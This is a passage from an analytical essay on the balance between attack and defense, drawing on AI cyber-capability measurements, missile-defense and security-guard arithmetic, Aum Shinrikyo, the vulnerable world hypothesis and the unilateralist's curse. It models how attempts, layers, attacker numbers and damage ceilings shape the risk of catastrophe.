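The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models carry out cyberattacks without human help. It estimates how long each hacking task in a set would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's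 GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

The newer models were too good for the test to measure precisely. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks on small company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed another attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. But these networks had no active defenses, and the model started with access to them. AISI says its results don't show how well the models would do against defended systems in the real world.

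Defenders also need some of the skills AISI tests, such as finding weaknesses. AISI's results therefore suggest that both sides could be moving along the curve quickly, but they don't show where the two sides are on it.

### Rising or falling?

We can't place software precisely on the curve without knowing how many flaws remain. If the guess of 70 to 80 percent is right, the programs that Mythos Preview examined are already past the peak, which is at 50 percent in the model. But the model assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. Suppose that each side finds eight of the ten flaws and the defender repairs only one, close to the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched by November. The attacker then expects 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 usable flaws, compared with 1.6 if the defender had repaired all eight.

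Most open-source software is probably still on the rising part of the curve if we count the flaws that have been fixed. Products whose makers can fix flaws quickly, such as Firefox, may be further along. The share of flaws that are patched will grow as maintainers work through the reports, though how long that takes is a separate problem.

Attackers also have many known flaws they have not yet used. According to *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, about 4,000 of the flaws published in 2025 were rated critical, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting. The essay attributes most of the difference to attackers' lack of time, which AI would relieve. It predicts that defense will win the contest over zero-days after a rough 2026 and 2027, but suggests that AI agents that break into live networks may favor attackers for a long time.

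### What scaling means for the two regimes

In software, offense may be dominant for some years but not at technological maturity, when a civilization has developed nearly every physically possible capability. By then, defenders might find and repair flaws before anyone could use them. A missile-like attack, which a defender can't saturate, could still favor offense at maturity.

In decentralized defense, a modest increase in effort can leave defenders worse off if attackers match it. In the ten-flaw program, raising both sides' effort from 2 to 5 increases the attacker's expected haul from 1.6 to 2.5. Defenders do better if they pass the peak quickly or get the tools first. At present, money for maintainers who write repairs would probably help more than money for finding additional flaws. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will shift its support in that direction. Progress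 will be uneven because each organization has its own defenses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the scaling result to organizations that lag in defense, which may remain exposed long after the best defenders are safe.

A temporary offensive advantage justifies at most temporary surveillance, such as monitoring who uses the most capable hacking tools until defenders catch up. Someone arguing for permanent surveillance would need to identify an attack that defenders could not fully block even once the technology had matured, or one so destructive that civilization might not survive until they could.

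## What if attackers need to succeed only once?

A defense that stops 999 attacks in 1,000 can still lose to attackers who keep trying. In 1984 the IRA, a paramilitary group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed a hotel in Brighton. The bomb killed five people but not its main target, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher. The group said afterwards, "we only have to be lucky once, you have to be lucky always." The Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated ‘Real IRA’ needs to ‘get lucky’ only once* suggests that a later splinter group kept attacking for the same reason.

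The success probability captures this threat better than the cost ratio does. Van Evera used it for conquest between states with comparable resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe extend it to other kinds of attack and to unequal budgets, under the name success-from-a-ratio. The analyst fixes R\*, the defender's investment divided by the attacker's, and asks how well the attacker can expect to do:

F_R\*(D) = F(D/R\*, D)

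In the running example, the defender spends $0.1 million against the attacker's $1 million, so R\* is 0.1 and the expected success of a single attempt is 0.001. By this measure defense has an enormous advantage, since an attacker who outspends the defender ten to one still fails 999 times in 1,000. But the civilization in the example faces 100 attempts a year.

### One success in many attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

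1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.001, the running example gives these results:

| Period | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 9.5% |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 50 years | 5,000 | 99.3% |
| 100 years | 10,000 | 99.995% |

To keep the risk below 1 percent over a century, the defender needs 1 − (1 − p)^10,000 to be less than 0.01, so p must fall to about one in a million, a thousand times lower than it is now. Whether the defender should have to meet that standard depends on how much harm one successful attack does.

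The cost ratio is 10:1 in favor of defense in every row of the table. It would be the same for any value of p if the cost per attempt didn't change, because one success takes 1/p attempts on average and both sides pay for every attempt.

The ratio applies to an attacker that pays for its own failures. A state that wanted one success would have to budget for about 1,000 attempts, or $1 billion, and might well give up. A thousand unconnected groups could make the same number of attempts, with each paying only for its own, about $1 million. The number of such groups depends on how many people want to attack and are able to.

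Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers and defenders both learn from failures, so p may rise or fall over time. The same weakness may also let several attacks succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that the defense stops everything and an even chance that it has a blind spot that lets through one attack in 500. The average is still one in 1,000, which means five expected successes in fifty years. But the chance of at least one success is 50 percent instead of 99.3 percent, and if the blind spot exists, the expected number is ten. Defenders would learn little from a first year without a successful attack, because even the flawed defense has an 82 percent chance of achieving that.

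### What another layer buys

The usual way to lower p is to stack several layers of defense that an attack must get past. If each layer lets through one attack in ten and the layers fail independently, three layers let through one in 1,000 and six let through one in a million. Each further tenfold cut in p then costs the same amount. If the first three layers cost $0.1 million per attempt, six would cost $0.2 million, so doubling the spending would cut p a thousandfold. Yet the cost ratio would fall from 10:1 to 5:1, as if the defense had become worse.

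Missile defense planners use the same arithmetic. In *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, Wilkening (1999) calculates that two layers that each destroy 97 percent of the warheads reaching them would together destroy about 99.9 percent, giving them roughly a 90 percent chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of 100. He assumes that common-mode failures, in which one fault defeats several defenses at once, are negligible between the layers. He adds that there are few ways to test this assumption under realistic wartime conditions.

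The same problem limits what a defender gains by firing more interceptors at each warhead. In Wilkening's model, a warhead that the radar fails to track, or that the system mistakes for a decoy, escapes every interceptor. The table uses two of his illustrative values, a 70 percent chance that an interceptor hits and a 99 percent chance that the system tracks and identifies the warhead.

| Interceptors per warhead | Warhead gets through if all misses are independent | Warhead gets through with a 1% common failure |
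|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30.7% |
| 2 | 9% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.0% |

After about the fourth interceptor, each additional one adds almost no protection. For the same reason, Wilkening finds that a defense can't have an 80 percent chance of stopping all of ten warheads, at any price, if its chance of tracking each one is below 97.8 percent.

### Failures that layers share

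US officials once claimed that the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), which protects American territory from long-range missiles, had an effectiveness in the "high 90s". According to Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), the claim assumed that four interceptors would be fired at each target. If it meant 97 percent and the interceptors failed independently, each had to work about 58 percent of the time. The test record was worse, with nine successes in 18 tests since 1999 and four in ten since the system's nominal deployment in 2004, according to Grego's *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time* (2017). If each interceptor works 40 to 50 percent of the time, a warhead has a 6 to 13 percent chance of getting past four of them. If five warheads are fired, the chance that at least one gets through is 28 to 50 percent.

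With interceptors that work half the time, each tenfold cut in p takes three or four more interceptors per warhead, which quickly uses up the stock. When GMD had 30 interceptors, officials told the Los Angeles Times that it would probably take four or five to destroy one warhead (*$40-billion missile defense system proves unreliable*, 2014). At that rate, the whole system could have handled six or seven warheads.

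All these figures assume that the interceptors fail independently, but at least two known faults were shared by multiple interceptors. *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (Grego 2014) describes a design flaw in one model of the part that strikes the warhead, in which vibration from the thrusters upset the guidance system. Four interceptors carrying that model could all have failed for this reason. An earlier test would presumably have exposed the flaw, but that test failed first because someone had left out a wire during manufacturing. Both models in service also had a battery problem, which appeared only when the testers made the conditions harder.

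Redundant parts in other machines have also failed together. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) cites a DC-10 airliner that had three hydraulic lines in case one or two broke, but lost all three in a single accident.

A defender who wants independent layers therefore has to buy different kinds of defense, which costs more than buying extra copies. One candidate for missile defense is interceptors in orbit. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that this would take several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars up front. They also think Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. ACDIS (2026), an arms control program at the University of Illinois, estimates that the United States has already spent over $500 billion on missile defense in 70 years. It quotes a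 2025 report by the American Physical Society, which found that no system had demonstrated an ability to intercept even one warhead during a nuclear attack.

Testing is even harder at the level the running example requires. To be 95 percent confident that p is below one in a million, a defender would need about three million realistic tests without a single failure. Anyone who claims such a low figure has probably multiplied attackers' success rates against several layers, which is accurate only if the layers fail independently.

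### When a layer adds a way in

Another layer of defense can even increase the risk. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned against responding to the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 by simply posting more guards at nuclear sites. A second engine protects an aircraft if the first fails, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the terrorists. Sagan adds that guards may shirk when they expect others to do the job, and that feeling safer may lead an organization to take more risks.

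Suppose each layer again lets through one attack in ten, but also adds a one in 100,000 chance per attempt that someone inside it helps the attacker past all the others. With five layers, p would be about 60 in a million, ten from ordinary failures and fifty from insiders. A sixth layer would cut ordinary failures to one in a million but raise the insider risk to sixty, so p would rise slightly. No number of layers would bring p down to the target of one in a million.

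The insider risk is real, although its size at nuclear sites is unclear. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a site that hires guards whenever people feel unsafe. Security rose at first but fell before it reached the desired level, because the site's ability to supervise its guards didn't grow with their number. Shirking made the decline worse, but overconfidence alone didn't cause one. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but Ghaffarzadegan had little data on real sites and built the model from Sagan's own hypotheses.

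Bunn replies in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that these arguments call for careful thought about the number of guards but don't show that adding guards is a mistake. A larger force can require two people to be present for any sensitive task, so one traitor is not enough. That seems right, and it would greatly change the calculation above. If an insider needed an accomplice, and each guard was disloyal independently with probability one in 100,000, the chance that both members of a given pair were disloyal would be one in ten billion. This figure would not hold if the same group recruited both guards, because their disloyalty would not be independent.

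### The intruder's dilemma

Many attacks are long sequences of steps, and a defender may be able to stop them at any step. The IRA's warning instead treats an attack as a single event that either works or doesn't. In computer security, *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) grants that an intruder often needs to break into only one machine to compromise a whole organization. But the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start responding. An intruder who takes over more machines leaves more signs, and so is more likely to be noticed.

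Bianco (2021) argues in *Five Lies and a Truth* that the saying that attackers need to be right once is based on the point of entry alone. An intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw has gained only a foothold. The defender may have been unable to detect the flaw but can still detect what the intruder does next.

Both pictures can be correct because one counts attempts and the other counts steps within an attempt. Suppose an attack takes m steps and the defender independently detects and stops each step with probability d. An attempt then succeeds with probability

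p = (1 − d)^m

More steps lower p, while more attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If d is 50 percent, the results are:

| Steps per attempt | One attempt succeeds | At least one success in a year (100 attempts) | At least one success in a century (10,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.3% | 99.99% |
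| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.95% |

Ten steps give nearly the same result as the running example, and twenty meet the target of less than 1 percent over a century. So a defender with only a 50 percent chance of detecting each step can still be very safe if the attack has enough steps. This advantage shrinks quickly when detection is poor. If d is 10 percent, an attack needs more than 130 steps before its chance of success falls to one in a million. Bejtlich notes that detection depends on how much of the network the security team can see, and that the team often doesn't control the computers it is meant to protect.

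Short attacks give the defender few chances. In another post, *Incident Detection Paradigms* (TaoSecurity, 2009), Bejtlich concedes that intruders are harder to detect when they stay for less time and take less data, but he considers both good for the defense. That is reasonable for theft, where an intruder who leaves early usually takes less, but not for an attack that does all its damage in one brief act, such as the release of a pathogen. The defender also has to detect the attack early enough for someone to stop it.

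Like layered defense, Bianco's argument works only if the chances to detect an intruder don't all fail for the same reason. An intruder using a trusted employee's password may look normal at every step. If one attacker in 1,000 has a method like that, p can't fall below one in 1,000, however many steps the attack takes. At least one success in a century is then almost certain again.

### Fewer attempts or more barriers

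Preventive surveillance adds a layer before the other defenses. Attackers have to recruit helpers, buy materials and practice before they attack, and the authorities might notice any of these activities. If p stayed at 0.001 for the attempts that got through, surveillance would have to stop 9,990 of the 10,000 attempts in a century to keep the overall risk below 1 percent, which is a failure rate of one in 1,000. It would help that much only if it failed for different reasons from the defenses behind it. Both could fail for the same reason if, for example, a surveillance official who knew how to get past them joined the attackers.

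The strength of a decentralized defense depends heavily on whether an attacker must get past all of the protections or only one. A pathogen may have to get past a building's air filter and then a vaccinated person's immune system, and each of these can be fairly weak if they fail independently. But if a thousand hospitals have one firewall each, a thief who would be satisfied with any hospital's records has to get past only one, and can pick the weakest. If all the hospitals bought the same firewall, a single flaw in it could let the thief into every one.

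## How much depends on the number of people able to attack?

The running example starts with 100 attempts a year and leaves open where they come from. That figure is the product of three others:

attempts per year = capable actors × share willing × attempts per willing actor per year

A capable actor is a person, group or state able to carry out the attack, whether or not it wants to. If 100 million people are capable, one in a million of them is willing, and each willing person tries once a year, there are 100 attempts a year. If only 10,000 people are capable, there is on average one attempt a century. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the expected interval between successful attacks is ten years in the first case and 100,000 years in the second. The cost ratio and the success probability are the same in both cases, so an analyst who used only those two measures would miss a ten-thousandfold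 difference in the expected rate of successful attacks.

### Undeterrable actors

Most people who could commit mass murder have no wish to, and fear of punishment restrains some of the rest. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He argues that human character varies so much that for almost any action, however self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it.

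Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable in this sense, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide. He offers no data for this figure. His closest evidence is that hackers have already disabled city services for ransom. He thinks far fewer people would be willing to use nuclear weapons. The share might also rise after a first attack, because everyone would then know it was possible.

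The number of attackers needed to devastate a civilization depends on the weapon. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One person could then destroy a city, but devastating civilization would take hundreds of people, though they wouldn't have to coordinate. He also imagines a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release, so one group would be enough. He thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years in that scenario.

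### Would halving their number help?

Bostrom argues that halving the number of undeterrable people would reduce the risk by perhaps only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many of them a new weapon would require. He suggests treating each order of magnitude for that number as about equally likely.

Suppose that 1,000 undeterrable people can use the weapon, and that the number needed for devastation is between 1 and 1,000, with its probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. That range covers three orders of magnitude. Halving the group to 500 prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000. That interval covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), so the chance that halving helps is 0.3/3, or 10 percent. For a group of a million, the range covers six orders of magnitude and the chance is 0.3/6, or 5 percent. Bostrom doesn't set out this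 calculation, but it reproduces his figures.

The argument assumes that there are many undeterrable people who can use the weapon. When the expected number is well below one, halving it halves the risk. If each capable person is independently willing with the same small probability, the chance that at least one is willing is about 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of attackers. With one willing person in a million, the results are:

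| Capable people | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving the willing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 10 | almost 100% | 99% |
| 100 million | 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If one attacker is enough, efforts to make people less willing to attack help a great deal in the first row and hardly at all in the last. Bostrom similarly thinks that if only the staff of certain laboratories can use a new and dangerous technique, screening job applicants could meaningfully reduce the risk for the first few years.

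The share of people willing to attack can also grow. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about what makes people undeterrable. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes many of them, so surveillance that drifted toward totalitarianism could create some of the attackers it was meant to catch. His main example is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. It would have to be large to cancel the benefit of effective surveillance. If monitoring stopped 90 percent of attempts, the number of willing people would have to rise tenfold for as many attempts to get through as without monitoring.

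### Are the willing also able?

Multiplying the number of capable people by the share of all people who are willing assumes that ability and willingness are independent. The best-documented test of this assumption is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman, Leighton et al., 2011) examines how the cult developed its weapons, partly through interviews with imprisoned members. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, summarizes its findings on the cult's biological weapons in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

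By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological program had pursued doctoral studies in virology. Yet the program seems to have harmed nobody. Members grew a huge quantity of liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin, but it had no effect on mice. One member reportedly fell into a fermenting tank, nearly drowned, and showed no signs of illness afterward. The cult's anthrax came from a vaccine strain. Bleek thinks that even with the right bacteria, the cult would probably have failed to grow or spread them.

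Part of the cult's problem was that some of the necessary skill can't easily be learned from books. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He contrasted this with chemical weapons, for which a suitably trained person can follow a recipe. The cult's intent to attack also made it harder to acquire the means. It avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections, presumably because the police could have traced the order. After three of its leaders were arrested in a land fraud case, it expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

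Aum's history also suggests that willingness to attack doesn't arise independently in each person. About a dozen people in the inner circle personally carried out the crimes, roughly one member in 800, far more than one in a million. Other members staffed the production facilities, often probably without knowing what they were making. For the inner circle, committing lesser crimes seems to have made it easier to commit greater ones and harder to leave. This one group also made many attempts, because its failures had few consequences. It sprayed its supposed toxin around Tokyo and near two US naval bases in 1990, turned to anthrax when it revived the program, and tried the toxin again in 1993. The police took samples after neighbors complained of a smell during one anthrax release, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

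People who already want to attack can try to acquire the skills, and this could matter more than the number of experts. Suppose that 180,000 people have the skills and one person in a million is willing. If skill and willingness are independent, we should expect 0.18 people to have both. But if 1 percent of the 8,000 willing people in the world acquired the skills, there would be 80, more than 400 times as many. Aum's failure suggests that even 1 percent would be too high for biological weapons in the 1990s. Bleek warns against generalizing from such a strange group, especially because much of its failure came from mistakes that others might avoid.

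The years since then provide only weak evidence. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* reports that several senior US figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. No terrorist attack on the scale they feared has happened since. But even assuming a constant rate, thirty years without such an attack rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates higher than about one a decade.

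### How long would a civilization last?

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turns the number of capable actors into an estimate of how long a civilization survives. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization, and *P* is the probability that any one of them uses it in a given year. They act independently, and the first use is always fatal. The chance of surviving *y* years is

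C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time is the value of *y* at which C(y) equals one half. When *P* is small, it is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

Sotos puts *E*, the number of people able to end civilization, at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have a median survival time of at least 1,000 years, each leader's chance of ending it in any year must be no more than about 1 in 2,900. For later risks from biotechnology, he counted about 1.5 million people who had written scientific articles on genetic techniques over eight years, nearly 180,000 of whom had written five or more. If all 180,000 could end civilization, the same median would require each person's yearly chance of doing so to be no more than about 1 in 250 million. Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms.

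If one in a million of those 180,000 people used the weapon each year, the median survival time would be about four years. This assumes that every attempt succeeds. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, as in the running example, the median would be nearly 4,000 years. Sotos treats better defense as a reduction in *E*, which works for a vaccine that blocks an attack completely but fits poorly with a defense that stops most attempts.

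Sotos also holds *E* and *P* constant. If *E* grew by 1 percent a year, a median of 600 years would fall to about 190. A lasting defense would lengthen the median, though Sotos replies that biology may permit a long series of different attacks, each requiring its own defense.

Sotos says that letting *P* vary around an average would only shorten survival. This is true if *P* differs from person to person, because one person who is certain to attack is enough to end civilization. But if *P* is the same for everyone and we are unsure what it is, survival is more likely than the average *P* suggests, for the same reason that uncertainty about a blind spot made at least one successful attack less likely. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what a given *E* would require than for predicting when civilization will end.

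### When well-meaning people decide alone

Harm can also come from people who want to help. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and some estimates are wrong. If anyone who thinks the action beneficial goes ahead, it happens even when only the most optimistic member favors it. The unilateralist's curse is the resulting tendency for groups to take harmful actions too often.

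In their model, the action has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate contains a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial. By the same formula as for repeated attacks, the chance that at least one person does so is about 50 percent with four people and 97 percent with twenty. The share of people who would act by mistake can therefore be much higher than the share who would attack on purpose. One such mistake could also give many more people the ability to attack. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out how the hydrogen bomb functions and published it because its staff thought nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War.

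Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should be less ready to act alone. They can consult one another, defer to the group, or act only if the benefit looks large. In one version of the model, each person should act only if they estimate the value of acting to be above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four.

Critics think the curse is less general than it sounds. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it doesn't affect all agents as such, and people who allow for their own errors can indeed avoid much of it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that even the people who proposed the principle concede that the historical record doesn't support it. That is a good reason not to apply the principle to every unpopular idea. It is less reassuring about publishing a method for making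 a pathogen, which nobody can withdraw once others have copied it.

### How fast does capability spread?

The spread of capability is easiest to see in software. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber capability. In February, the institute had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, so the lag is about one to one and a half doublings. Once people have downloaded a model, the company that released it can't withdraw it or refuse to serve suspicious users. Restricting access to the best model therefore limits the number of capable attackers for months rather than years.

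Biology also requires work by hand, and the evidence is different there. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) note that the best language models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. They ran a randomized trial with 153 novices to find out whether this helps beginners in a real laboratory. Of those with help from a language model, 5.2 percent completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

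These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. The trial found no sign of a large benefit, but it was so small that it could easily have missed a doubling in the success rate. It also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger ones released since. About one novice in 17 succeeded overall, so the tasks were hard but possible for beginners. Making and releasing a weapon would require more than these tasks, as Aum's experience showed.

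### A few states or millions of people

When only a few states are able to attack, other governments know who they are and can negotiate with them, inspect their facilities and try to change their incentives. Bostrom notes that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike wouldn't be very alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to. But ordinary motives, such as fear of being attacked first, may lead states to strike. A more peaceful attitude in even one or two governments could greatly reduce that danger. Surveillance of private citizens would do little to reduce it, and Bostrom observes that states with strong control at home have fought the bloodiest wars.

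If 100 million people are able to attack, nobody can negotiate with each of them, and even if 99.9999 percent keep an agreement, 100 will break it. Finding those 100 is also hard, because a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless people would flag about a million of them. If only 10,000 people were able to attack, the same test would wrongly flag about 100, and an agency could investigate each one.

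It therefore makes sense to keep the number of people able to attack small where possible. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines. Such rules have to apply in every country, and they work only while the attack depends on something scarce. Once millions of people are able to attack, a government must either monitor them all or rely on defenses that work no matter who attacks.

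## Does it matter whether the harm of one attack is bounded?

The number of people able to attack affects how often attacks succeed, but not how much harm each successful attack does. The damage ceiling is the most harm one successful attack can do. By this measure, offense is dominant if a single success can do irreversible harm, even if defense takes few resources and rarely fails. Harm is bounded if a civilization can survive it and learn from it, and unbounded if it can grow until the civilization cannot recover.

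In the running example, one attack succeeds every ten years on average. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year. A large economy can absorb that, and the defender can treat protection like any other expense. Halving the number of successes is worth up to $50 million a year. If one success ends civilization, then with the same attempts, the same defense and the same 10:1 cost ratio, civilization's expected survival time is ten years.

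*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, an essay on conflict deaths, treats destructiveness as distinct from offense dominance. The distinction is reasonable, since a bomber that defenders nearly always shoot down may still carry a highly destructive bomb. But an analyst can choose harm as the measure of success in the contest success function, and has to do so when asking whether a civilization will survive.

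A low limit on the harm of one attack isn't enough for safety either. A million attempts a year instead of 100 would result in 1,000 successes and $1 trillion of damage, close to 1 percent of world output. Bostrom therefore counts a world as vulnerable if moderate harm is extremely easy to cause, as well as if extreme harm is moderately easy to cause.

### What survivors learn

Suppose that defenders study each successful attack and halve the probability of success afterwards. The expected waits for the first three successes are then 10, 20 and 40 years. The seventh success is expected after 1,270 years, compared with 70 years if defenders don't learn. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the total over those 1,270 years is $7 billion with learning and about $127 billion without it. If the harm is unbounded, the first success, expected after ten years, leaves nobody to learn from it.

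Airline hijacking is a well-documented case of learning from attacks. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) used records of 1,101 attempts between 1931 and 2003 and found that new attempts became less likely once airports had metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints. It also describes an economic model by Landes, who estimated that if the United States had not begun screening passengers in 1973 and the chance of catching hijackers had stayed at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 67 hijackings over the next four years in addition to the 11 that occurred. If that is right, the new measures prevented about 80 to 85 percent of the hijackings that would otherwise have happened. However, Landes extrapolated from a period that ended in 1972, a peak year for hijackings for ransom, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

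Attackers also learned from earlier hijackings. In November 1971 a man calling himself D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000, parachuted from the airliner and was never found, and many imitators followed. Holden's analysis of US hijackings from 1968 to 1972, which Dugan and colleagues summarize, found that each successful hijacking for ransom led to two more attempts on average, with a median delay of 44 days. Failed hijackings had no such effect. Even if a society survives a successful attack, that success may therefore lead to more attacks until defenders respond. The response may also not stop the most dangerous attackers, since Dugan and colleagues found that the measures they examined had no significant effect on terrorist hijackings.

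On September 11, 2001, crews and passengers were reluctant to resist the hijackers. That may have been sensible with hijackers who wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, but these hijackers wanted to crash the planes. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, consider this reluctance one reason for the scale of the losses, which reached as much as $200 billion. People partly adapted within hours, as passengers on the fourth plane heard about the other three and fought back. Regulators then made airlines fit hardened cockpit doors by 2003, at a cost of $300 million to $500 million over ten years.

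Pilots have to open the cockpit doors during flight for meals and toilet breaks, and an attacker who got in then could use the door as protection. Stewart and Mueller estimate that a second barrier on every US airliner, costing $13.5 million a year in total, would be worthwhile if terrorists made one otherwise successful attack every 200 years. Air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year and would be worthwhile only if there were more than two such attacks every year. Defenders did learn, but some of the measures they adopted were poor value.

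It was also specific to one kind of attack, since a cockpit door doesn't stop a bomb in the hold. Attackers might switch methods, but *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) cites a long line of crime research finding that such displacement is far from inevitable. Prevention often reduces crime in places it wasn't meant to protect.

Decentralized defense works well when harm is bounded, because many defenders can try different protections and copy whatever works. This only works if the failures are survivable.

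### How much harm is too much?

Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of the population is now about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. The Great Depression reduced world output by 15 percent or less, and output mostly recovered within a few years.

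He sets the threshold well below extinction because he wants to know what would justify drastic surveillance and global governance, and people who dislike both might accept them to prevent disasters much smaller than extinction. But the other 85 percent of humanity could rebuild and learn, so the harm from devastation in his sense could be bounded. They might still suffer several disasters while learning. Even if each attack halved the chance of the next, the running example would produce three such disasters in an average of 70 years.

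No war has come close to the threshold. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* notes that the worst conflicts have killed barely more than 1 percent of humanity, but argues that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600. A commenter on the essay replies that the English Civil War killed 4.5 percent of the country's population and hardly affected the world total. On that view, destructive wars that countries once fought at different times now happen simultaneously. This would still raise the maximum damage to civilization as a whole, because fewer places would escape a given war and help the others recover.

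Whether an easy attack could do unbounded harm is an open question. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls simple methods of enormous destruction that are almost impossible to govern "recipes for ruin". Under the rival view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, civilization is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance.

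To show how such a recipe could go unsuspected, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide normally puts fires out, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Once they learn enough chemistry, any of them with a little oxygen and a strong spark can start a fire that spreads through the sand and consumes everything. Billions of years without a fire would not have been good evidence of safety, because chance tries very few arrangements of matter, while a knowledgeable person can search for the dangerous ones. Nielsen doesn't claim that Earth has such a recipe, but his example shows that we couldn't rule one out just because nothing like it has ever happened.

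### Learning without a disaster

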